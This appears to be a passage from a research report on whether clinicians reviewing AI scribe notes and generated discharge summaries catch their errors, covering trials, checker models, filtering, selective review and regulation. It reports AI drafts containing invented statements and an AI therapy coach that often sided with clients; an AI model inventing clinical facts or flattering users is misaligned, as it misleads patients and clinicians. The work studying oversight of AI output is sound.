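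Whether clinicians add or delete text may be more informative than how much they change. In a Melbourne emergency department, doctors who used an AI scribe for 248 notes added a median of 50 words to each note and deleted a median of zero, according to *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. Doctors can repair omissions by adding text, but they usually have to delete text to remove an invented statement. Nobody audited the notes, so it is unclear whether the drafts contained few false statements or the doctors left most of them in.

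Records of when clinicians sign notes have a similar limitation. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of an emergency department network, found that clinicians using AI completed notes 3.4 hours earlier, and notes for discharged patients 6.0 hours earlier. But 164 clinicians who wrote notes both ways spent about as long actively editing with AI as without it (medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes). They finished earlier because they started earlier, which a hospital looking only at signing times might have mistaken for skimming.

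None of these studies appears to report whether the same clinicians edit less after months of good drafts, although the experiments on rare errors suggest that they would. There also seem to be no published figures from live use on how quickly doctors sign generated discharge summaries or how many they leave unedited.

### How much checking would the saved minutes buy?

Hospitals buy AI scribes to save time, but thorough checking takes time. To verify a note fully, a doctor has to replay the consultation or at least read the transcript, and to verify a discharge summary, she has to reread the record. We can estimate from the randomised trials how much checking she could do before the software stopped saving her time.

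*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla or to their usual methods. Physicians with Nabla reduced their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those with DAX showed no significant change. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds in the Nabla group and from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds in the control group, so the Nabla group saved 23 seconds more per note.

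That average is low partly because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, the saving was about 78 seconds per visit.

A 24-week trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger effect. The 66 practitioners received Abridge's scribe in stages, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that summarises the trial, reports a saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation a day.

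Observational studies report similar figures. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, in which those who adopted AI scribes spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, although most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. Clinicians' estimates of the time saved are therefore an unreliable measure of how much time they have for checking.

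The table converts these savings into checking time, assuming 15-minute consultations, speech at 150 words a minute and, for the Los Angeles trial, 16 patients a day. The reading speed of 240 words a minute comes from the Melbourne study, which estimated that reading all 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each.

| Setting | Minutes saved per day | Consultations a doctor could replay | Transcripts a doctor could read |
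|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, randomised trial | 21.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Los Angeles, randomised trial (Nabla) | 6.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Five academic centres, observational | 16.0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| One medical group, observational | 13.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The time savings in the table already account for clinicians' usual checking, so they show how much more checking clinicians could do before losing the time they saved. In Wisconsin, a doctor with 16 patients could spend 12 minutes rereading all her drafts and still save time, but she would have to rely on memory to notice what they left out. If she compared more than two or three notes with their transcripts, she would lose the time the scribe had saved her.

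Discharge summaries are even harder to check. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) report a randomised pilot at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 ophthalmology doctors wrote discharge documents for six simulated patients. Doctors who started from generated drafts finished summaries 59 seconds sooner and referral letters 53 seconds later than those who wrote their own, but neither difference was statistically significant. A one-minute saving would cover a tenth of the ten minutes that residents in the New York University study spent with the record of a four-to-eight-day stay.

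This arithmetic somewhat overstates the checking that scribes require, since clinicians can catch most of the important errors without verifying every sentence against a recording. Scribes may also have benefits besides saving time. Both scribe groups in the Los Angeles trial reported less exhaustion than the control group, but none of these trials tested whether that benefit would last if clinicians spent all the saved time on checking.

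### Is reviewed text better than what clinicians write alone?

Manufacturers' best reply is that clinicians also make mistakes when they work unaided. Clinical Services Journal's *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail* reports that England's patient safety investigator, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), found that information about diagnoses, medicines and follow-up in ordinary discharge summaries is often late, incomplete or missing, and that patients have been harmed as a result. Doctors also paste old text into notes without updating it. Even if a reviewed draft is far from perfect, a patient is better off if it contains fewer harmful errors than the note her doctor would otherwise have written.

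A fair test of clinician review has to score the text after review. Many comparisons score the raw draft instead, which shows how much correction the draft needs but not how well the clinician corrects it.

| Study | Design | Generated text compared with clinicians' text |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored before review** | | |
| *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* | 292 pairs from a Dutch hospital, eight blinded clinicians | Less complete, similarly correct, more concise |
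| EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* | Five recorded cases, 11 scribes, 18 human note takers, 30 blinded raters | Lower overall quality in all five cases |
| Takayama and colleagues | Six simulated patients, blinded raters, score out of 10 | Summaries 6.0 against 6.9; referrals 5.3 against 6.8 |
| **Scored after review** | | |
| Takayama and colleagues | As above | Summaries 7.8 against 6.9; referrals 8.0 against 6.8 |
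| Small and colleagues | 100 real admissions, residents edited both versions | More complete, but more invented or erroneous content |

Before review, the generated text was generally no better than the clinicians' and often worse. In the Dutch study, both assessors trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the generated ones, though they rated the two about equally correct.

The Kyoto trial is the strongest evidence in the manufacturers' favour because it scored the same drafts before and after review. Review raised the average score by 1.8 points for summaries and 2.7 for referrals, from below that of the clinicians' unaided work to above it. The reviewed drafts' advantage was statistically significant for referrals but not for summaries in the main analysis.

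Those scores reflect one ophthalmologist's judgement of quality in each case, not a count of errors. The raters could often tell which documents doctors had written alone, so the blinding was imperfect. The hospital department had also helped to develop the software. The unreviewed drafts scored about as well as the clinicians' documents on possible harm, so the gap that review closed was partly in accuracy and partly in wording and concision, which matter much less to a patient.

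The New York study's results are less reassuring, because the edited drafts contained more errors than the physicians' text. Small and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that such drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The comparison was demanding, because a resident had also worked on the physicians' text, which doesn't always happen with hospital notes. Senior doctors attributed many of the errors to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. The tool had to summarise its own summaries to fit GPT-4's limits, which newer models don't need to do, so a repeat with a current model might well produce different results.

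Other studies suggest that review improves some aspects of a text more than others. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and medicine, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes from speech recognition software. That is far better than in the experiment with drafted replies, where doctors caught a third of the errors, but speech recognition errors are often easier to see.

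*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) found much less benefit. In that simulation, an AI system called g-AMIE drafted a note and a message to the patient, and a primary care physician edited and authorised them. The physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit in about 40% of cases. Independent evaluators compared the edited and unedited versions and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and management plans. The evaluators often disagreed, which may have made a real improvement hard to detect. Taken with the Kyoto results, this suggests that doctors improve a draft's presentation more reliably than its clinical judgment, though the two studies differed too much to establish this.

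In hospitals that already employ human scribes, the alternative to a generated draft is one written by a person. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a pilot of 710 emergency visits in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section for adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. They also typed significantly more of the note themselves with the AI scribe. The extra time may have gone into checking, into adding what the software missed, or both. Note quality with the AI scribe was similar for adults but lower for children.

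Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the Wisconsin trial found no loss of note quality. This is reassuring evidence from real clinics, but a general quality score can stay level while rare, dangerous errors become more common. In the Los Angeles trial, physicians using either scribe reported seeing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

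The manufacturers' reply is a persuasive argument for using the software, and the evidence so far makes it plausible for some documents, but it is a weaker argument for treating review as a control. Suppose that 5% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch 30% of those errors, leaving serious errors in 3.5% of signed notes. If clinicians writing alone make a serious error in 4% of notes, the software is an improvement, even though reviewers missed most of its errors. A manufacturer could then truthfully say that reviewed notes are safer than unaided ones, but could not use that result to claim a high detection rate.

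The two kinds of text may also contain different kinds of errors, as they did in New York. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more invented details if fewer diagnoses were missing. The next doctor would need to know about this trade-off, because she may have learned to distrust gaps in a colleague's notes but not explicit statements such as "No headache or visual disturbance".

### What incident reports can show

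Incident reports can prove that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes explain how. They can't show how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody knows how many drafts clinicians signed or how many errors went unreported. An error also can't be reported until someone notices it. A GP who signs a note with the wrong dose is best placed to report the mistake, but she is unlikely to know about it. A pharmacist or another doctor may question the record months later, and by then the mistake may look like the GP's own slip rather than an error in the software's draft.

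Britain's MHRA received five reports about ambient scribes through its Yellow Card scheme in the 12 months to the start of May 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a trade publication for the health service. The reports concerned incorrect information, failures to save files, and patients' consent. Experts told HSJ they would have expected more reports. HSJ searched the reporting website for the 23 scribe suppliers registered with NHS England and found only three. The MHRA said people could have used a separate form, and it later added the missing suppliers.

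The Davis physicians judged that 5.3% of drafts contained a potentially serious error. At that rate, their two-month pilot would have produced about 400 such drafts. Those were American drafts before review, so the figure doesn't predict harm in Britain. Still, five reports is far fewer, which could mean that doctors caught almost everything, that the errors they missed did no harm, or that hardly anyone reported them. We can't tell which from the count alone.

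On 6 August 2026, HSSIB launched an investigation into ambient scribes in hospitals, according to *AVT* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, and that research and NHS projects have focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients. HSSIB also doubts that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are mature enough to reveal new risks.

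HSSIB's investigation concentrates on acute hospital care for adults, not general practice, where doctors already use scribes widely. It will examine how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, what risks they pose, and how people understand accountability for their safety, locally and nationally. Mills & Reeve expects it to include scribes that are not medical devices, whose makers have no duty under device law to monitor them after sale. As of December 2026, HSSIB has published no findings and is still inviting patients, families and staff to describe their experiences. It expects to report in summer 2027.

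## Which changes to software and workflow help reviewers catch more?

The most tested change is removing invented statements from the draft before the clinician sees it. Researchers have also tried several ways to help clinicians find errors themselves, but mostly with diagnostic advice rather than notes. Nearly all of these measures help less with omissions than with errors visible on the screen.

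### Links from each sentence to its source

A source link connects a generated sentence to the lines of the transcript or entries in the patient's record that it came from. The clinician clicks on the sentence to see that text or hear a few seconds of the recording. *BLUEmed* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in clinical text, mentions a system called TRACSUM that requires a citation for every sentence of a summary.

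Links save time, because the clinician no longer has to search a whole transcript to check one statement. In the invented consultation about aching shoulders, a link to the audio would let the GP hear "fifteen" where the note has 50 mg, but a link to the transcript would show her the same wrong "fifty". The line denying headaches has no source, so its link would be missing or would lead to something irrelevant. Links would not help her notice that the note omits the ulcer, because there is no sentence about it to click on.

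Suppose a note has 20 sentences and each sentence's link takes four seconds to open and read. Checking them all would take 80 seconds per note, or 21 minutes a day for 16 patients, which is nearly all the time the scribe saved in the Wisconsin trial. Checking only five sentences per note, such as those about medicines and allergies, would take about five minutes a day. Links could plausibly help reviewers catch more errors, but no published experiment appears to have compared how many planted errors they catch with and without links.

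### A second model that checks the draft

A second language model can compare the draft with the transcript and report discrepancies. It doesn't tire, so it helps compensate for the lapses of attention that affect people who check many drafts with few errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested LLM judges on pairs of notes that differed by one error. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight simple designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the paper, this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine.

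Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The table shows how often they flagged a note when they saw it without its twin.

| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best simple design with few false alarms | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Lists facts, then checks each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
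| Lists and checks facts within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

A checker that lists facts could catch the missing ulcer, because the patient mentioned it aloud. But even the best such checker missed more than 60% of omissions, and both methods failed when the note stated the fact elsewhere. The thresholds set on these test notes also did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

A flag's value depends on how common omissions are. If one note in five left out something important, the single prompt would flag 74 incomplete notes and about 50 complete ones per 1,000 notes. If only one in 50 did, it would flag about seven incomplete notes and 61 complete ones, and clinicians would soon have good reason to ignore the flags.

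Ordinary accuracy scores can hide false alarms, since a checker that flags every note as wrong will find every error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) therefore counts a success only when a model correctly classifies both the erroneous note and its corrected version. In most cases where a model flagged both notes, it had located the erroneous sentence but failed to classify the corrected version as right. Such a checker might still help by pointing a clinician to a sentence, as long as the clinician makes the decision.

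### Marking doubtful passages

Software can use a checker's results, or the drafting model's own uncertainty, to highlight passages that need attention. This helps when errors are rare, because the clinician should find them much more often in highlighted passages than in the text as a whole. Highlighting adds little review time if most of the highlights are right.

The best evidence is the trial described earlier, in which coloured accuracy ratings, together with the model's benchmark results, raised physicians' diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points. *AI Triage in Primary Care* recommends uncertainty indicators and a compulsory override step for high-risk cases, but as design advice rather than tested interventions. A model's own uncertainty is also an unreliable guide. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites research showing that medical models with high diagnostic performance don't necessarily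 abstain when they should.

Highlights may also draw attention away from everything else. In the small NHS screening study, readers with AI prompts missed far more of the cancers that the software failed to mark. A scribe that highlights invented statements but cannot detect omissions could similarly make the GP less likely to consider what is missing from the note.

### Explaining an output or withholding it

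An explanation shows the clinician what led the model to its output, so she can reject a conclusion based on a bad reason. The FDA's fourth criterion for decision support depends on a similar idea.

A University of Michigan team tested explanations of AI predictions in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The clinicians were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, and they judged written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, each clinician diagnosed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three of which were systematically biased. Their accuracy was 73% without AI.

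| Model | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its explanation highlighted body fat on the X-ray. This gave clinicians a clue that the model's reason was irrelevant, yet explanations recovered only about two of the eleven percentage points of accuracy lost. The study's lead author, Sarah Jabbour, says in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that researchers still need to develop explanations clinicians can understand.

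The study undermines the assumption that clinicians will reject bad advice once they can see the reason for it. However, it tested highlights on X-rays, so it does not show that a quoted guideline or a link to the transcript would fail.

Later studies of medical images also found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI plus highlighted regions, and the gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. Another experiment measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 non-experts, who preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the AI to reach a different answer. Greater trust could make automation bias worse. *MDEF-AI*,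 a paper on evaluating decision support, reports that explanations do not consistently improve decisions.

The Michigan team then tried hiding suspect predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians cases of respiratory failure with up to three possible causes, each needing its own treatment. For some clinicians, the software replaced wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the predictions the researchers had identified as potentially harmful.

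| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions stopped the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The effect seemed to occur mainly in clinicians who had not used AI decision support before, but the study was too small to establish that.

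These results probably make the method look better than it is, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Software in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. An AI scribe that left a doubtful allergy blank might cause a similar problem if the next doctor took the blank to mean no allergy, though nobody appears to have tested this.

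### Judging before seeing the output

Another way to reduce automation bias is to have clinicians record a diagnosis and plan before they see the software's output, then make a final decision. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to require this in every case, to keep the clinician's errors independent of the software's and make disagreements visible. They would send each disagreement to a second clinician who has seen neither answer.

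*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends storing the initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, so that a hospital can count how often clinicians changed a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI result. It also describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. The software therefore did not improve accuracy in this experiment, even though the operators judged first, but five patients are too few for a firm conclusion.

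There are other reasons to doubt that judging first helps. The pathology experts described earlier judged every image alone first and still moved about halfway towards the model's estimates. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which cognitive forcing, a related technique that prompts people to reconsider their reasoning, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. No trial appears to have tested whether judging first helps clinicians review generated notes.

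A clinician may need only a few seconds to decide on a diagnosis before seeing the software's suggestion. But making a GP write a whole consultation note before seeing the draft would defeat the purpose of the draft. She could instead type just the essentials before it opens, such as "polymyalgia, prednisolone 15 mg, past ulcer". The software could then compare her line with the draft and show her the wrong dose and the missing ulcer. At 20 seconds per patient, this would take about five minutes a day.

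Evidence from TORTUS's scribe weakly supports this idea. In the case study that the company wrote for the MHRA, clinicians typed extra information in 15% of real consultations, and the notes from those consultations contained a higher share of supported statements. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the typed text counts as a source. Clinicians also chose when to add it, so those consultations may have differed in other ways.

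### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

Seeded errors address reviewers' tendency to miss more errors when errors are rare. Airport security services have long used a version called threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, the screener responds, and a message then reveals that the weapon was artificial. Screeners see targets more often and get immediate feedback.

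The system gives airports a detection rate for artificial weapons, but its effect on the detection of real ones is much harder to establish because real weapons are rare and airports seldom learn about those that get through. Laboratory evidence is more direct. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people miss fewer of the rare targets that followed. The baggage-screening game described earlier suggests that planted errors would have to resemble the rare, dangerous ones, since players who found common items still missed the rarest.

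No clinical trial appears to have tested whether planting errors in generated text keeps reviewers alert. The breast screening study by Evans and colleagues showed that a working clinic can insert test cases unnoticed, but it was designed to measure detection, not to improve it.

A planted error is more dangerous in a clinical note than in an X-ray of a bag, because other people use the note. If a hospital planted errors in 100 real drafts and clinicians caught a third, they would sign about 67 notes that still contained planted errors. The software would have to hold every note with a planted error after signature, reveal the error and restore the original text before anyone else could read it. A delay or software fault could let a false dose reach a pharmacist.

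Using fictional patients would avoid that danger. A hospital could add fictional messages to an inbox or fictional scans to a reading list. Adding one for every 50 real cases would increase the work by 2%. Fictional patients wouldn't work for ambient scribes, because a GP would know she had never met the patient.

### Reviewing everything or reviewing a selection

Selective review focuses clinicians' time on the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in about 350,000 conversations over ten months. Clients of Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, had these conversations with an AI coach between therapy sessions. Three of the five authors work for the company, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

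No clinician approves the coach's replies before the client reads them. A separate model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it detects a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and alerts the therapist. Another model later scores every conversation for quality. Psychologists and social workers read a selection weighted towards conversations with safety events, low scores or unusual length, plus a random sample of unflagged conversations.

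Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues say that this captured "a substantial proportion" of the problems, but they don't report how many conversations the model flagged or how many problems it missed. If the four-to-one ratio holds for all conversations, the share of problems in the flagged group depends on the share flagged, f:

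share of problems in the flagged group = 4f ÷ (1 + 3f)

| Conversations flagged | Problems in the flagged group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 80% |

A selector that flagged a tenth of conversations would leave more than two thirds of the problems in conversations that clinicians rarely read.

Selective review is better at finding recurring faults. The company's reviewers noticed that the coach often took the client's side in conflicts with other people. The company traced part of the problem to how much of the earlier conversation the model could use, and reduced it. Reviewers can find such a pattern without seeing every instance, but a later improvement does not help a client already harmed in an unflagged conversation.

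Suppose 10,000 drafts contain 100 errors, and clinicians who read every draft catch 30. If they read only a flagged quarter that contains 57 of the errors, and the extra time per draft lets them catch 60% of those, they will catch 34. If they read only a flagged tenth that contains 31, they will catch about 18 at the same rate. For omissions, the best checker described above flagged 37% of affected notes, so selective review at that rate would catch about 22 in 100. When a selector cannot detect a type of error, reviewers can catch those errors only in drafts flagged for other reasons.

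Amoei and colleagues prefer selective review, triggered by signs such as unsupported citations, answers that change when the model runs again, and rare or urgent cases. They call a comparison with uniform review the natural next study, so there is no direct evidence yet that selective review is better. For scribe notes, reading every draft quickly and checking selected ones fully seems more sensible than leaving most notes unread. The GP has to sign them anyway, and she may remember something that any selection method would miss.

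### Filtering the draft before anyone reads it

TORTUS's filter, the Shell, deletes or rewrites unsupported statements before the clinician sees the note. According to TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell*, the automated verifiers that find these statements also check each change. Deletion is faster but can remove useful context. Rewriting keeps more of it but makes the clinician wait longer for the note, without adding to her reading time.

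The company's Airlock tests also measured the share of a note's passages that had no support in the source. The table gives the results with TORTUS's other safeguard switched off.

| | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Filter on | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The filter removed about 86% of unsupported passages from the simulated notes and two thirds from the real ones. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that the filter was consistently effective in both settings. The tests measured its effect on drafts, not on signed notes.

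TORTUS reports a larger reduction of 92.7%, from a separate background test on more than 150,000 consultations with detected hallucinations. The same verifiers found the hallucinations and judged whether the filter had fixed them, so the figure excludes any they could not recognise. The company also promises that "no unsupported content makes it into the final note", but by its own count up to 14% of notes still contained some.

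A strong argument for relying on such filters before readers is that they work on every note, including the last one of a long clinic. ISO 14971 also ranks protective measures like these above instructions to check. Physicians caught only about a third of planted errors in drafted replies. Although the task is different, a filter that removes two thirds of invented statements does much better than that, even if nobody reads the result.

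However, cleaner notes may make readers less careful about the errors that remain. Participants in the MHRA's workshops expected this to happen as users came to trust a product. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 invented statements and 300 omissions, and readers catch 30% of each, leaving 280 errors. If a filter removes two thirds of the invented statements but readers then catch only 10% of the remaining errors, they leave 30 invented statements and 270 omissions, or 300 errors in total. If the drafts had contained only 100 omissions, the same changes would have reduced the total from 140 to 120.

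Filtering first is therefore the better policy for invented statements, but a manufacturer cannot assume that it makes the whole note safer. TORTUS did not measure omissions in the Airlock tests, and the filter could cause them by deleting true statements that it fails to match to the transcript.

Users do not currently see the filter's edits, according to X-on's *How The Shell supports reliable AI for clinicians*, so clinicians would have trouble noticing such a mistake. Showing the edits could also alert clinicians to questions they had not asked. In the invented consultation, a filter that worked properly would delete "No headache or visual disturbance", making the GP's note more accurate. If it also showed her the deleted line, she might realise that she had never asked about these symptoms, and telephone the patient.

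## How could a manufacturer prove that review works?

A manufacturer could prove that review works by having typical clinicians review drafts with known errors under ordinary working conditions, then counting the errors left in the signed text. It would need to repeat the test after some months of use, because clinicians may check less once they trust the product. Device regulators don't specifically ask for this test, though some of their requirements are similar.

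### What regulators already ask of devices

Usability engineering means predicting the mistakes people will make with a device and designing it to prevent them. Manufacturers usually follow the international standard IEC 62366-1. They list the situations in which a user's mistake could cause harm, try out early designs with users, and then test the finished design. The FDA calls the final test human factors validation. Its 2016 guidance recommends that at least 15 people from each distinct user group carry out the critical tasks in simulated conditions. The testers watch for mistakes and ask the participants why they made them.

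This test can reveal a low detection rate only if the drafts contain errors. If every draft is correct, the test shows only that clinicians can open, edit and sign a note. If one draft gives a steroid dose of 50 mg instead of 15, and clinicians catch such errors a third of the time, about ten of the 15 participants will miss it and the problem will be obvious. But the test is too small to establish a high detection rate. Even if all 15 participants corrected the dose, the manufacturer could claim with 95% confidence only that clinicians catch more than about 82% of such errors. Participants are also usually new to the product and know that someone is watching, so the test can't show how they will check their thousandth note.

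Reader studies test the clinician and software together. The FDA often asks for them when software marks or diagnoses abnormalities on medical images. Several clinicians read the same set of cases with and without the software, and the manufacturer compares their accuracy. The average result can be good even when the detection rate is low, as in this invented study of 200 cases.

| | Cases | Right without software | Right with software |
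|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 180 | 148 | 171 |
| Software wrong | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| All cases | 200 | 160 (80%) | 177 (88.5%) |

The software raises accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, which is a good reason to use it. But the readers overrule only 6 of its 20 errors, although they would have got 12 of those 20 cases right on their own. A regulator would see this only if the manufacturer reported the second row separately and included enough software errors to make the figure meaningful.

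Products outside device law face none of these requirements. Class I devices must meet usability requirements, but their makers generally certify the devices themselves, so no outside assessor checks whether the test drafts contained errors. A hospital could still require a test using drafts that contain errors in its contract with the supplier.

Drug developers are working on a similar problem. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to validate AI agents that help plan and run clinical trials. Developers rate a task's risk before applying any controls, then specify human review as a control and validate it as part of the workflow. This order would stop a scribe's maker from rating its product's initial risk as low on the grounds that a doctor signs the notes. The framework is based on published sources and interviews with 18 experts, and it does not measure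 how well any reviewer performed.

### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA came closer to addressing this question in the second phase of its AI Airlock. In its programme report, published in June 2026, it concluded that human oversight may be "inadequate to treat as a 'fixed' safety control". Users may examine output less closely as they grow familiar with consistently accurate software, so a control that worked at launch could weaken without any change to the product.

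Alongside this conclusion, the report gives a precision of 0.989 for TORTUS's scribe, meaning that about one passage in 90 had no support in the source in the company's tests on real consultations. The tests did not measure omissions or what clinicians would have corrected, so the figure is evidence about the drafts, not about clinicians' review of them. The idea that such accuracy makes clinicians less careful came from participants in the MHRA's workshops.

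The idea that clinicians become less careful is credible, because people in experiments missed more targets when targets were rare. But the Airlock did not observe this in any clinician, so the MHRA was right to say only that it "may" happen.

Some members of the MHRA's expert committee wanted a scribe's automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee that accuracy themselves. The committee also heard a proposal to combine the frequency of errors with their severity, although people can often judge severity only afterwards.

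The Airlock's other generative documentation tool was Safe Summarisation, which NHS England is developing to summarise hospital stays. It extracts quotations from the patient's notes, drafts a summary from them, and generates a list of points for the clinician to check. The clinician can accept each section, send it for editing or have someone rewrite it. NHS England planned to test whether users came to rely on the summaries too much but did not do so because, according to its case study for the MHRA, it lacked the time and an established group of users. The tests it completed used synthetic patient notes.

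In one of those tests, NHS England replaced the underlying language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Automated scores for completeness and conciseness improved, but readability fell, apparently because the new model packed more information into each section. A denser summary might leave out less but be harder to review. NHS England didn't test this, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detection rate measured with one model will hold for the next.

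Participants who discussed the tool at a workshop in February 2026 questioned whether clinician review would remain a reliable safeguard as users gained confidence, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. They attributed over-reliance to the software, the setting and work pressure rather than blaming individual clinicians. They agreed that manufacturers are responsible for designs that support real checking, and suggested that someone has to manage changes in the quality of oversight. These were informed judgments, but the workshop had no data from clinics to test them.

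The programme report then makes recommendations to three groups.

| For | Recommendation on human oversight |
|---|---|
| The MHRA | Publish guidance on when human review is meaningful, how to demonstrate it, and how to tell whether its effectiveness changes |
| Manufacturers | Propose and validate oversight suited to the product and setting, then monitor whether it remains meaningful |
| Approved bodies, which certify devices in Britain | Continue to assess whether human review is appropriate, and consider how to evaluate it over a product's life |

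The report also suggests that manufacturers monitor how users behave, particularly when the manufacturer counts oversight as a risk control. If the MHRA turned these recommendations into requirements, a manufacturer could no longer rely on an instruction to check the draft. For now the recommendations are only "for consideration", and they include no detection rate or study design. The MHRA also has no power to apply them to scribes that are not devices.

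### A study of one product

Suppose the maker of the scribe in the invented consultation claims in its risk file that GPs catch 95% of serious errors, and makes this claim separately for wrong doses, omissions and invented statements. The following study could test the claim.

The company starts by comparing a large sample of unreviewed drafts with the recordings to find out which errors its software makes. Clinicians from outside the company sort these errors by type and severity. The company then plants similar errors in otherwise typical drafts. If it planted only absurd mistakes, such as a dose of 5,000 mg, GPs would catch nearly all of them and the result would be useless. The drafts should keep their usual small faults, because correcting a misspelt street name may distract a GP from noticing that the draft omits an ulcer.

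Actors play the patients, so each GP has a conversation to remember and no real patient is at risk. A session has 16 consultations of 15 minutes each, with the usual interruptions and a queue of messages. The GP works with the same screen, transcript and recording she has in her own clinic. If her practice deletes its recordings, she gets no recording in the study.

Two of the 16 drafts each contain a serious error planted by the company. The GPs must not know which drafts the company has altered, and ideally should not know that it has altered any. They can agree in advance to join a study of clinical documentation and learn its full purpose afterwards. This arrangement is common in psychology, but an ethics committee should approve it.

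An assessor counts an error as caught only if the signed note is correct. An edit alone doesn't count, because several physicians in the experiment on patient messages edited a draft but left its error in. The assessor also records any new errors the GPs introduce, and doesn't know which drafts contained planted errors until scoring is complete.

The company publishes the detection rate it has to reach before the study begins. As calculated earlier, a claim of more than 95% needs at least 59 planted errors of each type, with no misses. It needs somewhat more here because one careful GP may catch everything and a careless one nothing. If each GP sees four errors, and the correlation between results for the same GP is 0.1, the usual adjustment is

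1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3

That raises the requirement to about 77 errors of each type, or 231 in all. At two errors per session, the study needs 116 sessions, which 58 GPs could complete in two half-days each. The trial would be larger than most described in this report, but small for a company with tens of thousands of users.

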